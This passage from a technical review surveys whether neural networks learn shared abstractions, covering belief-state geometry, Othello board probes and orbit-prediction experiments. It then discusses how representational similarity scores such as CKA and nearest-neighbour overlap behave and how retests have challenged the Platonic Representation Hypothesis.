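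The fractal found for Mess3 could reflect the network's forecasts of the next symbol rather than its beliefs, because in that process similar beliefs give similar forecasts. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a network on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that records whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol forecasts. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between forecasts (R² = 0.31). The match with belief states appeared only when they combined the activations from every layer.

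A belief state mediates between past and future, so a near-perfect predictor has to contain the information in it. But that information need not be linearly recoverable, and Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the 36-state task in which it isn't. The linear geometry is therefore a finding about what training produces. Shai and colleagues also cite a project that found the same geometry in recurrent networks, so it isn't specific to transformers. They did not intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether the networks use this geometry to update their predictions.

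### Othello boards

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model has 25 million parameters and makes legal moves more than 99% of the time.

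The correct abstraction is the current position, since it determines which moves are legal. Li and colleagues trained a small non-linear probe for each square, and these probes could read off whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the board representation has a causal role.

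The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then worked. These labels suit the task better because they make the rule for a legal move the same on every turn. They contain the same information as the original labels for anyone who knows whose turn it is. A researcher who tested for human-compatibility with only the obvious human labels would therefore have underestimated how simply the network encodes the board.

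Quite different models also represent the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover it even from a one-layer version. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the reliance on probes, but still finds support for that hypothesis after training seven families of language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the game.

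### What a network does with a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for abstractions without looking inside the network. If a network represents its data in terms of board positions, it should use them when it learns something new from a few examples. They call their test an inductive bias probe, since inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

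The Othello test gave every position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a trained network (trained it further) on 100 labelled move sequences, and then checked the network's labels for other sequences. This was repeated with 100 different labellings. Two sequences that lead to the same position should get the same label, and sequences that lead to different positions should often get different ones. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same position consistently and 0.62 for telling positions apart. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The networks were also more likely to confuse two positions if both allowed the same legal moves, which suggests that they generalise partly from the legal moves instead of the whole board.

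Vafa and colleagues got a more favourable result when they fine-tuned the networks to report which colour had more discs. The transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. This result probably differs from the low scores on the random-label test because of the tasks. Counting discs is a simple function of the individual squares, but with random labels, two positions that differ by one disc get unrelated labels. A network that encodes the board square by square would tend to give similar positions similar labels, which would lower its score on the random-label test. The low scores are therefore better evidence that the network doesn't treat each position as a single unit than that it doesn't represent the board.

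### Orbits without Newton

The best-known result from Vafa and colleagues concerns planets. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of positions. The network learned to predict the next position with an R² above 0.9999. They then tested whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the force between a planet and its star is

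*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

They first fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, including two true values from each test system. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, so the network could not have determined the scale of the force without those values. Finally, they ran symbolic regression on the network's predictions to find a short formula that fits them.

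The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the most similar known cases, and the search then found Newton's law all five times. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for different parts of the data.

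A small test also covered three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) blame the fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment but left the network's weights unchanged and trained only a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, and training on it weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance.

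They also found a case where fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Networks trained to simulate supernovae predicted them badly, and a linear probe for internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised this to 0.71, so it had taught the network the quantity it was meant to detect. These results make fine-tuning look unreliable as a test of what a network already contains. They don't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who asked how the network generalises when it learns a new task. The formula from the linear probe also only approximated Newton's law, because it contained a leftover function of distance and mass in addition to a 1/*r*² term.

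Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept the negative result and look for its cause. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as an unrelated symbol, so it had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly (a linear map from the symbols' embeddings to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86), which makes it hard to compute distances accurately. Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors.

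Newton's law still did not appear until they changed how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues the curve, much as Kepler described orbits, while one given only two positions computes something close to the force, as Newton did. The long-history networks also made more accurate predictions. The difference in what the networks compute is one of degree, since a linear probe can read both the ellipse and the force fairly well from either network, and Liu and colleagues did not test which one the network uses.

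This result counts against a simple version of convergence, because networks learned two different abstractions of the same physical system depending on one design choice. It is less of a problem for the theory of natural latents, because any reasonably long stretch of an orbit reveals the shape of its ellipse, while the force changes from moment to moment. Redundancy therefore favours Kepler's description, and the fact that physicists consider Newton's laws deeper does not show that a network that learned ellipses missed the natural abstraction.

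### From toy worlds to large models

The worlds in these experiments are tiny. The processes that Shai and colleagues used had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, nobody can calculate the ideal observer's beliefs, and a full list of them would be longer than the list of the model's activations. If language models represent belief states, they must compress them, and we don't know what information they discard. Large models may not use neat algorithms either. Vafa and colleagues cite research in which language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general method.

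Some work on simulated physics is closer to real science. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predict the motion of turbulent gas and the outer layers of a giant star. For the turbulent gas, symbolic regression on the output of a linear probe gave an internal energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true figure of 1.5. The probes worked where the networks predicted well and failed on the supernova simulations. But the researchers knew which quantity to look for, and people studying networks trained on real measurements often don't.

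Toy experiments may also understate convergence, because each network usually learns only one task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this with a world made of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. The networks received code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three, but never the coordinates.

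Networks trained on one type of question arranged the cities in quite different ways. Distance questions produced thread-like shapes and angle questions produced a curved sheet, and the arrangements varied substantially even between seeds. Training on two or three types of question made the networks much more alike, even when they had no type in common. Park measured this with centred kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. The average levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. A network trained on all seven types arranged the cities in a recognisable world map. If training on more varied tasks makes networks more alike in general, large models trained on varied data should be more similar to each other than toy networks are.

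Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to see whether the seven-task network would place them on its map. Fine-tuning on angle questions about the new cities also made the network much better at answering the other types of question about them. After fine-tuning on distance questions, however, it could answer only distance questions about them, even though it already had a good map and the distances contained enough information to locate each new city.

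## Scoring the similarity of two networks' representations

Park could check a network's map of cities against real geography. For most networks nobody knows the correct arrangement, so researchers run the same inputs through two networks and calculate a single number that measures how similar their activations are. More than 100 such measures exist. The popular ones can give conflicting results on whether two networks have learned similar representations, even when the networks differ only in their random seed.

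### Differences that should not count

A researcher can't just subtract one network's activations from the other's, because the two layers may have different numbers of units. Even if the numbers match, the units may be in a different order or, as in the earlier gear example, hold blends of the same properties. That kind of blending only rotates or reflects the same arrangement of points. A useful score should therefore stay the same when we reorder the units, rotate or reflect the points, or multiply every activation by the same constant.

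It is less clear whether a score should also ignore stretching, or any other linear map that the next layer could undo. One reason to ignore such maps is that replacing the activations *X* with *XM* and the next layer's weights *W* with *M*⁻¹*W* doesn't change the network's output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, gave two reasons not to ignore them. If a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, a linear map can generally turn any arrangement of those inputs into any other, so a score that ignores all such maps gives the same result for every network. Such a score would also miss that networks with different seeds tend to agree on the directions in which their activations vary most. The distances between inputs depend mainly on those directions.

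One way to ignore rotation is to compare how similarly a network represents different inputs, instead of comparing the activations themselves. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved that two networks have identical tables of similarities between inputs exactly when their representations are both rotations of one shared representation. They also trained ten small image networks from different seeds and looked for rotations that would align their representations. In the last hidden layer, a shared representation plus rotations explained 91% of the variance for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 89% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The fit was worse in earlier layers and in a larger architecture.

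### Five common scores

Let *X* be a table of network A's activations, with one row for each of *n* inputs and one column for each unit, and let *Y* be the same for network B. We subtract each column's average to give it mean zero. Below, ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of *M*'s squared entries.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. The researcher calculates the distance between network A's representations of each pair of inputs, does the same for network B, ranks the distances within each network, and correlates the two sets of ranks.

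Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, uses dot products instead of distances. The table *XX*ᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in network A. CKA is the cosine of the angle between this table and *YY*ᵀ when each is written out as one long list, which simplifies to

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier sums, and repeats this until it has *p* pairs, where *p* is the number of units in the smaller layer. The score is the average of the correlations, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/*p*. A variant called SVCCA first discards directions with little variance, and another called PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that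 account for more of the representation.

For the Procrustes distance, the researcher scales both tables so that ‖*X*‖ = ‖*Y*‖ = 1, adds columns of zeros to the narrower one, and finds the rotation or reflection *R* that brings *Y* closest to *X*. The squared distance is

*d*² = min ‖*X* − *YR*‖² = 2 − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2.

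The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the *k* inputs closest to each input *i*. If *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*) are those sets in the two networks, the score is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*.

Unrelated representations get *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

### Four items in two networks

Suppose network A has one unit and places four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11. Network B has two units and places the same items at (0, 0), (0, 3), (4, 0) and (4, 3). In both networks, items 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are items 3 and 4. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1 is therefore 1.

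To calculate CKA, first subtract the averages. A's column becomes −5.5, −4.5, 4.5, 5.5. B's columns become −2, −2, 2, 2 and −1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5. Then:

- *X*ᵀ*X* = 5.5² + 4.5² + 4.5² + 5.5² = 101.
- *Y*ᵀ*Y* has 16 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ = √(16² + 9²) ≈ 18.36.
- *Y*ᵀ*X* has the entries 40 and 3, so ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² = 1,609.

CKA is 1,609 / (101 × 18.36), or about 0.87. The other scores give different results again:

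| Score | Result | Reason | What else leaves it unchanged, besides rotation and uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | 1 | The items form the same pairs | Any change that keeps the same neighbours |
| CCA | 1 | A's position is exactly 2.5 times B's first coordinate plus a third of its second | Any invertible linear map |
| Linear CKA | 0.87 | The pairs are far apart in A but not in B | Nothing in general |
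| RSA, with ordinary distances | 0.74 | Item 3 is closer to item 2 than to item 1 in A, but not in B | Any change that keeps the order of the distances |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0.40 (0 is perfect) | No rotation turns a line into a rectangle | Nothing in general |

The neighbour score can change abruptly. If we narrow B's rectangle from 4 to 3.1, the score stays at 1. If we narrow it further to 2.9, every item has a new nearest neighbour and the score falls to 0, although CKA falls only from 0.73 to 0.68 between 3.1 and 2.9. The score also depends on *k*. With the original rectangle and *k* = 2, it is 0.75, barely above the chance level of 0.67.

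CKA uses numerical relations among all the inputs, while the neighbour score uses only the identities of nearby ones, so the two scores differ in two ways at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with another score. For each network, all the inputs are joined by the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree), and the score is the share of links that the two networks have in common. Like the neighbour score, it ignores exact distances, but it covers the whole arrangement. In the example, both networks link items 1 and 2 and items 3 and 4, but they connect the two pairs differently, so the score is 2/3.

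You and colleagues can also make either score sensitive to distance by multiplying each shared neighbour or link by exp(−|log *d*_A − log *d*_B|/τ), where *d*_A and *d*_B are the corresponding distances in networks A and B after rescaling. A smaller τ penalises differences in distance more heavily. This would lower the neighbour score in the example, because the gap within a pair is about a tenth of the gap between pairs in A but three quarters of it in B.

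### Recognising the same layer in another network

Researchers need an independent way to check whether a similarity score is any good. Kornblith and colleagues assumed that if two networks differ only in their random seed, each layer of one should be most similar to the same layer of the other. They trained ten image networks and checked how often each score identified the corresponding layer. CKA did so 99.3% of the time, PWCCA did so 11.1% of the time, and no version of CCA or SVCCA did so more than 15.1% of the time. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every score passed the test to some extent and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

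*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) found that PWCCA also did badly on BERT models. It rated the seventh layers of two models with different seeds as less similar to each other than one model's seventh layer was to any of its other layers. CKA, by contrast, rated layers a few steps apart in one model as less similar than the same layer in models with different seeds.

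A newer way to test similarity scores is to measure how well they separate families of architectures. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared 35 vision models and calculated how far the scores for pairs within a family exceeded those for pairs from different families, in units of the typical spread. RSA separated the families best, at 3.95, followed by soft matching, which pairs up individual units without rotation, at 3.59, and Procrustes at 3.03. Predicting one network's activations from the other's with an unrestricted linear map scored only 2.02.

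This ranking is useful for detecting differences between models, but it doesn't identify the best score for testing the NAH. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may really have converged. If two architectures learn the same abstractions and differ only in incidental details, a score that separates them sharply may be measuring those details.

### Tracking changes that alter behaviour

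A good score should also detect damage to a representation. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those with the least variance, and trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from what remained. They also recorded at what point in the deletion each score showed the damaged layer to be less similar to the original than a layer from another seed.

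| Score | Share of directions deleted before the score registers it | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA is insensitive here because it weights each direction according to its variance. Suppose two networks share one feature with a standard deviation of 10, and each also has a private feature, unrelated to the other's, with a standard deviation of 1. Their CKA is 0.9999, while their average canonical correlation is 0.5. Two networks could therefore have almost perfect CKA even if one lacked an abstraction that the other represented with low variance but relied on. Ding and colleagues found Procrustes to be the most consistent compromise over a wider set of tests, although on one group of models no score predicted differences in behaviour better than chance.

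CKA can also fall without the models learning to do the task differently. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attempt to make language models differ by training them to have low CKA with each other. The CKA between their representations fell, but their predictions remained very similar.

### When a few images or dimensions decide the score

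A single input can make CKA fall sharply. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) consider two identical copies of a representation, then move one point in the second copy further and further away. Eventually that point accounts for nearly all the variance in the second copy, and CKA falls to roughly 1/*n* times a usually modest factor, where *n* is the number of inputs. With 10,000 images, that is close to 0. In a real network, they had to move the point a long way to get this effect.

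They also moved one class of images away from the others without crossing class boundaries. CKA again fell to almost 0, even though the same linear classifier could sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Finally, they retrained a network to produce whatever CKA scores they chose between its own layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. They could make all the layers look alike, or make the grid of scores form a Christmas tree. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally.

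Davari and colleagues did not intend to discredit CKA, and noted that many applications may never run into these problems. But ordinary training can produce something similar. According to CKA, very deep or wide image networks often contain long runs of layers with almost identical representations. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced this to a small group of images that produce unusually large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. Leaving out the most extreme 10% of images removed the pattern in all three networks examined, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them.

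The preferred colour varies with the seed, so this effect can give two networks a low CKA even if they arrange most of the other images in much the same way. A researcher who reports only the overall score can't distinguish this from a general failure to converge.

A related problem in language models is that individual dimensions can have extreme values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas the largest in Llama-3-8B are 30 to 40. In models with such extreme values, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the affected layers. As that share approaches 100% in both models, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between their highest-variance directions. Some researchers now remove the extreme dimensions before calculating CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), for example, drops the five with the highest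 variance. This is sensible if those dimensions carry little of interest, but five is a convention, and a different cut-off could change the result.

### No score wins every test

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison so far, covering 24 similarity scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others use networks that should differ in a known way, for example because some were trained on random labels. The last checks whether a score falls as two layers of the same network get further apart.

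CKA came first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. The best score for vision, which is little used, measures the overlap between sets of nearest neighbours. RSA, which had separated Wu and colleagues' model families well, did not stand out. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which reuses the benchmark to test new scores, also describes performance as "very task-dependent".

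One of the tests is especially relevant to the NAH because it checks whether a score can distinguish networks that rely on different features. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial cue to the training data that indicated the correct label, reliably for some networks and unreliably for others. They checked whether a score rated networks with equally reliable cues as more similar to each other than to the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA achieved 1.00 on this test for an image network but 0.38 for BERT, where none of the 24 scores did better than 0.64. In that setting, two language models could depend on quite different features without any of the scores reliably showing it.

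Researchers who want to claim convergence should therefore report several scores that ignore different properties of the representations. If CKA and the neighbour score both rise, the result is less likely to be due to a few extreme inputs or one arbitrary choice of *k*. If they disagree, as in the rectangle example, the disagreement can show whether the networks share groupings but not distances.

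### What a high score supports

A high score is evidence that two networks agree about certain relations among the chosen inputs, such as which ones are close together, but the networks may still use those relations differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to language models from eight families. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.906 on problems where they gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different answers. It was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those most models solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics problems.

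They then divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models seemed to encode the questions in similar ways but produce their answers differently. The exact values are uncertain because each difficulty group contained only about 200 problems, and CKA can be spuriously high when units greatly outnumber inputs, a known bias listed in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026). The comparison between same and different answers is especially hard to interpret if it used unequal numbers of problems.

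Usama and Chang also trained a probe on one model to predict when that model would be right, then applied it to other models. There it was 66% accurate, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed at most 5.5% of answers. This suggests the models made little use of the information they shared, though they could have relied on a copy of it elsewhere.

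A high score also doesn't show which concepts two networks share. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) uses CKA to compare language models with different seeds because CKA doesn't require their units to match, but notes that, like any overall similarity score, it can't by itself identify the specific features they share. The choice of inputs can hide even a complete difference in concepts. Suppose one network represents only colour and another only shape. If every test image shows either a red square or a blue circle, both networks divide the images into the same two groups, and their CKA is 1. If we add red circles and blue squares so that all four combinations are equally common, their CKA drops to 0.

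## Whether more capable models converge: the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its retests

Park's small networks grew more alike when they trained on more varied tasks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI models in general are also becoming more alike. According to the hypothesis (PRH), networks with different objectives and different training data, even images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events, and more capable models supposedly recover more of those events.

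Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect more capable models to converge. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so broader training narrows the options. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to get close to the best one. Deep networks also seem to favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues conjecture that this preference grows with network size.

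### What the models might converge to

To make "a statistical model of reality" precise, Huh and colleagues analyse an idealised contrastive learner. This kind of network receives pairs of observations, some of which occurred close together and some of which are random pairings, and learns to tell the two apart. Suppose it scores each pair by the dot product of the two representations. The odds that *a* and *b* are a genuine pair are proportional to P(*a*, *b*)/(P(*a*)P(*b*)), where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability of seeing them together. The best possible score is the logarithm of those odds, so a perfectly trained learner has

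f(*a*)·f(*b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))] + *c*,

where *c* is a constant. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*. For example, if gulls and beaches each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. If they were unrelated, the PMI would be 0.

Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one caption. Gulls and beaches then have the same PMI in the images as in the captions. An image model and a text model would therefore have the same dot products between events, apart from the constant, and the same distances.

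Huh and colleagues illustrate the idea with colours. They built one map of colours from how often pixels of any two colours appear near each other in photographs, and others from language models trained only on text. All the maps roughly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, object that PMI may differ between datasets and between images and text. They also point out that a representation with at most a few thousand dimensions can reproduce the PMI of billions of items only if the table of PMI values has a simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does. In practice, many contrastive models also learn a scaling parameter, which changes the optimal solution. It is unclear how the result applies to ordinary language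 models, which predict the next word instead of classifying pairs. Huh and colleagues themselves describe PMI as only one candidate for the shared representation.

### 1,024 images and their captions

The main experiment compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with several kinds of vision model. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models. They cut off extreme activations and scaled every representation to the same length, then calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 10 for every pair of layers and reported the highest score.

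Language models that predicted text better matched vision models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. Language models that were closer to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP, which was trained with captions, matched language models more closely than vision models trained on images alone did, but its match weakened after further training to classify images.

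The highest score was only about 0.16, so an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain. They chose the neighbour score after finding only a very weak trend with CKA, and the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours.

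"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of 19 classification tasks had representations more similar to one another. But most of these models were small networks trained on a wide range of real and artificial image sets, so some of the differences among the weaker ones may come from their unusual training data.

### How this differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis

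The PRH is close to the convergence part of the NAH, but it is about the geometry of representations, so even perfect agreement between models wouldn't test claim 1b, that abstractions form a discrete set. The PRH also doesn't require the shared representation to consist of human concepts, though the colour experiment suggests that some of it may match human perception.

Huh and colleagues limit the hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a specialised system may do better with shortcuts. They also accept that models can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information. A photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example.

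In other ways the PRH claims more than the NAH. It predicts that models' representations will keep growing more similar as the models become more capable, towards a single representation that fixes all the distances between inputs. The NAH requires only that different systems draw on the same set of abstractions. Two networks that both represent speed and temperature but weight them differently would satisfy the NAH but count against the strict form of the PRH.

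### Scores that rise with size alone

More capable models are usually deeper and wider, with more units per layer. Gröger and colleagues showed that both properties can raise similarity scores even when two networks have nothing in common.

Width affects CKA because CKA sums the squared covariances between one network's units and the other's. With *n* inputs, two unrelated units with variance 1 have an average squared covariance of 1/(*n* − 1). Squares are never negative, so they add up to an average total of *d*_A*d*_B/(*n* − 1) for unrelated layers of widths *d*_A and *d*_B. If both layers have *d* independent, equally variable units, CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*) after normalisation. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of 128 units would score about 0.11, layers of 1,024 units about 0.50, and layers of 4,096 units about 0.80. The effect is smaller in real networks, where a few directions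 often hold much of the variance.

Width has no such effect on the neighbour score, whose chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1) depends only on the numbers of neighbours and inputs. For *k* = 10, this gives:

- With *n* = 1,024, chance overlap is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. Two unrelated networks share about one neighbour for every ten inputs.
- With *n* = 1,000,000, it is 10/999,999, or about 0.00001. They share about one neighbour for every 10,000 inputs.

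Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 noisy scores tends to be above average even if the models are unrelated. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks, the maximum CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the problem.

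### Calibration with shuffled captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole analysis on mismatched data:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. Use the same shuffle for every layer, recalculate all the scores, and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 200.
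4. Rank the real result together with the 200 shuffled ones and find the value 95% of the way up (the 191st of 201). This is the threshold τ.
5. Convert the real score *s* into (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ.

With a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score stays at 1. Shuffling breaks only the pairing between images and captions and leaves the width and depth of both models unchanged, so the threshold shows how high a score could be without that pairing.

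They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for the Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85, as expected, because that score's chance level is low and unaffected by width.

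A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. If two models matched on all distances, they would also match on all neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. Gröger and colleagues named their conclusion the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one.

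Their tests on video gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with model size, while neighbour overlap rose with language-model capability only for the larger video models.

### From a thousand captions to fifteen million

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Among 1,024 Wikipedia images, a vision model's closest match to a photograph of a car might be any other vehicle, and a language model given the car's caption might pick the same vehicle only because there are few alternatives. In a collection of millions, the vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

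*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 examples as queries and searching for their neighbours in much larger collections. For DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the score with *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 examples to 0.008 among 15 million. With *k* = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches that survived were near-duplicates that the filtering had missed.

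Pairs of models of the same type scored much higher. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a large collection doesn't by itself eliminate neighbour overlap.

As the collection grew from 1,024 examples to 15 million, the agreement score between images and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but relative to chance, agreement rose from about 14 times the expected level to about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance isn't enough to show convergence, since two identical representations would agree on neighbours at every scale. Their argument is convincing against the strict form of the PRH, but the remaining overlap shows that the models have something in common.

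The score barely changed when Koepke and colleagues increased *k* in proportion to the size of the collection, using *k* = *n*/100. In a collection of a million examples, that means comparing sets of 10,000 neighbours. The original experiment used 10 neighbours among 1,024 examples, which is also about one in a hundred, so they argue that it measured agreement about broad categories. Among a million examples, the advantage of better language models disappeared with *k* = 10 and returned with *k* = 10,000.

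Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, agree that enlarging the collection makes the test stricter, and argue that this explains at least part of the collapse. They measured overlap with *k* = 10 in sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs. Each doubling reduced the median overlap between vision and language models by about a third, compared with about 14% for pairs of vision models and less than 1% for pairs of language models that differed only in their seed. Chance overlap halves with each doubling. Raising *k* from 10 to 100 changed the median by no more than 4% when the collection grew in proportion.

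These results don't really contradict Koepke and colleagues. They show that scores from collections of different sizes are comparable only if *k* changes with the size. They also show that some pairs of models still agree at fine scales, while most of the agreement between vision and language models disappears.

### When an image has several captions

Each Wikipedia image came with one caption, although people can describe a photograph in many ways. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. The neighbour score fell as they added more captions per image or more images per prompt, even when they counted any caption of the right image, or any image from the right prompt, as a match.

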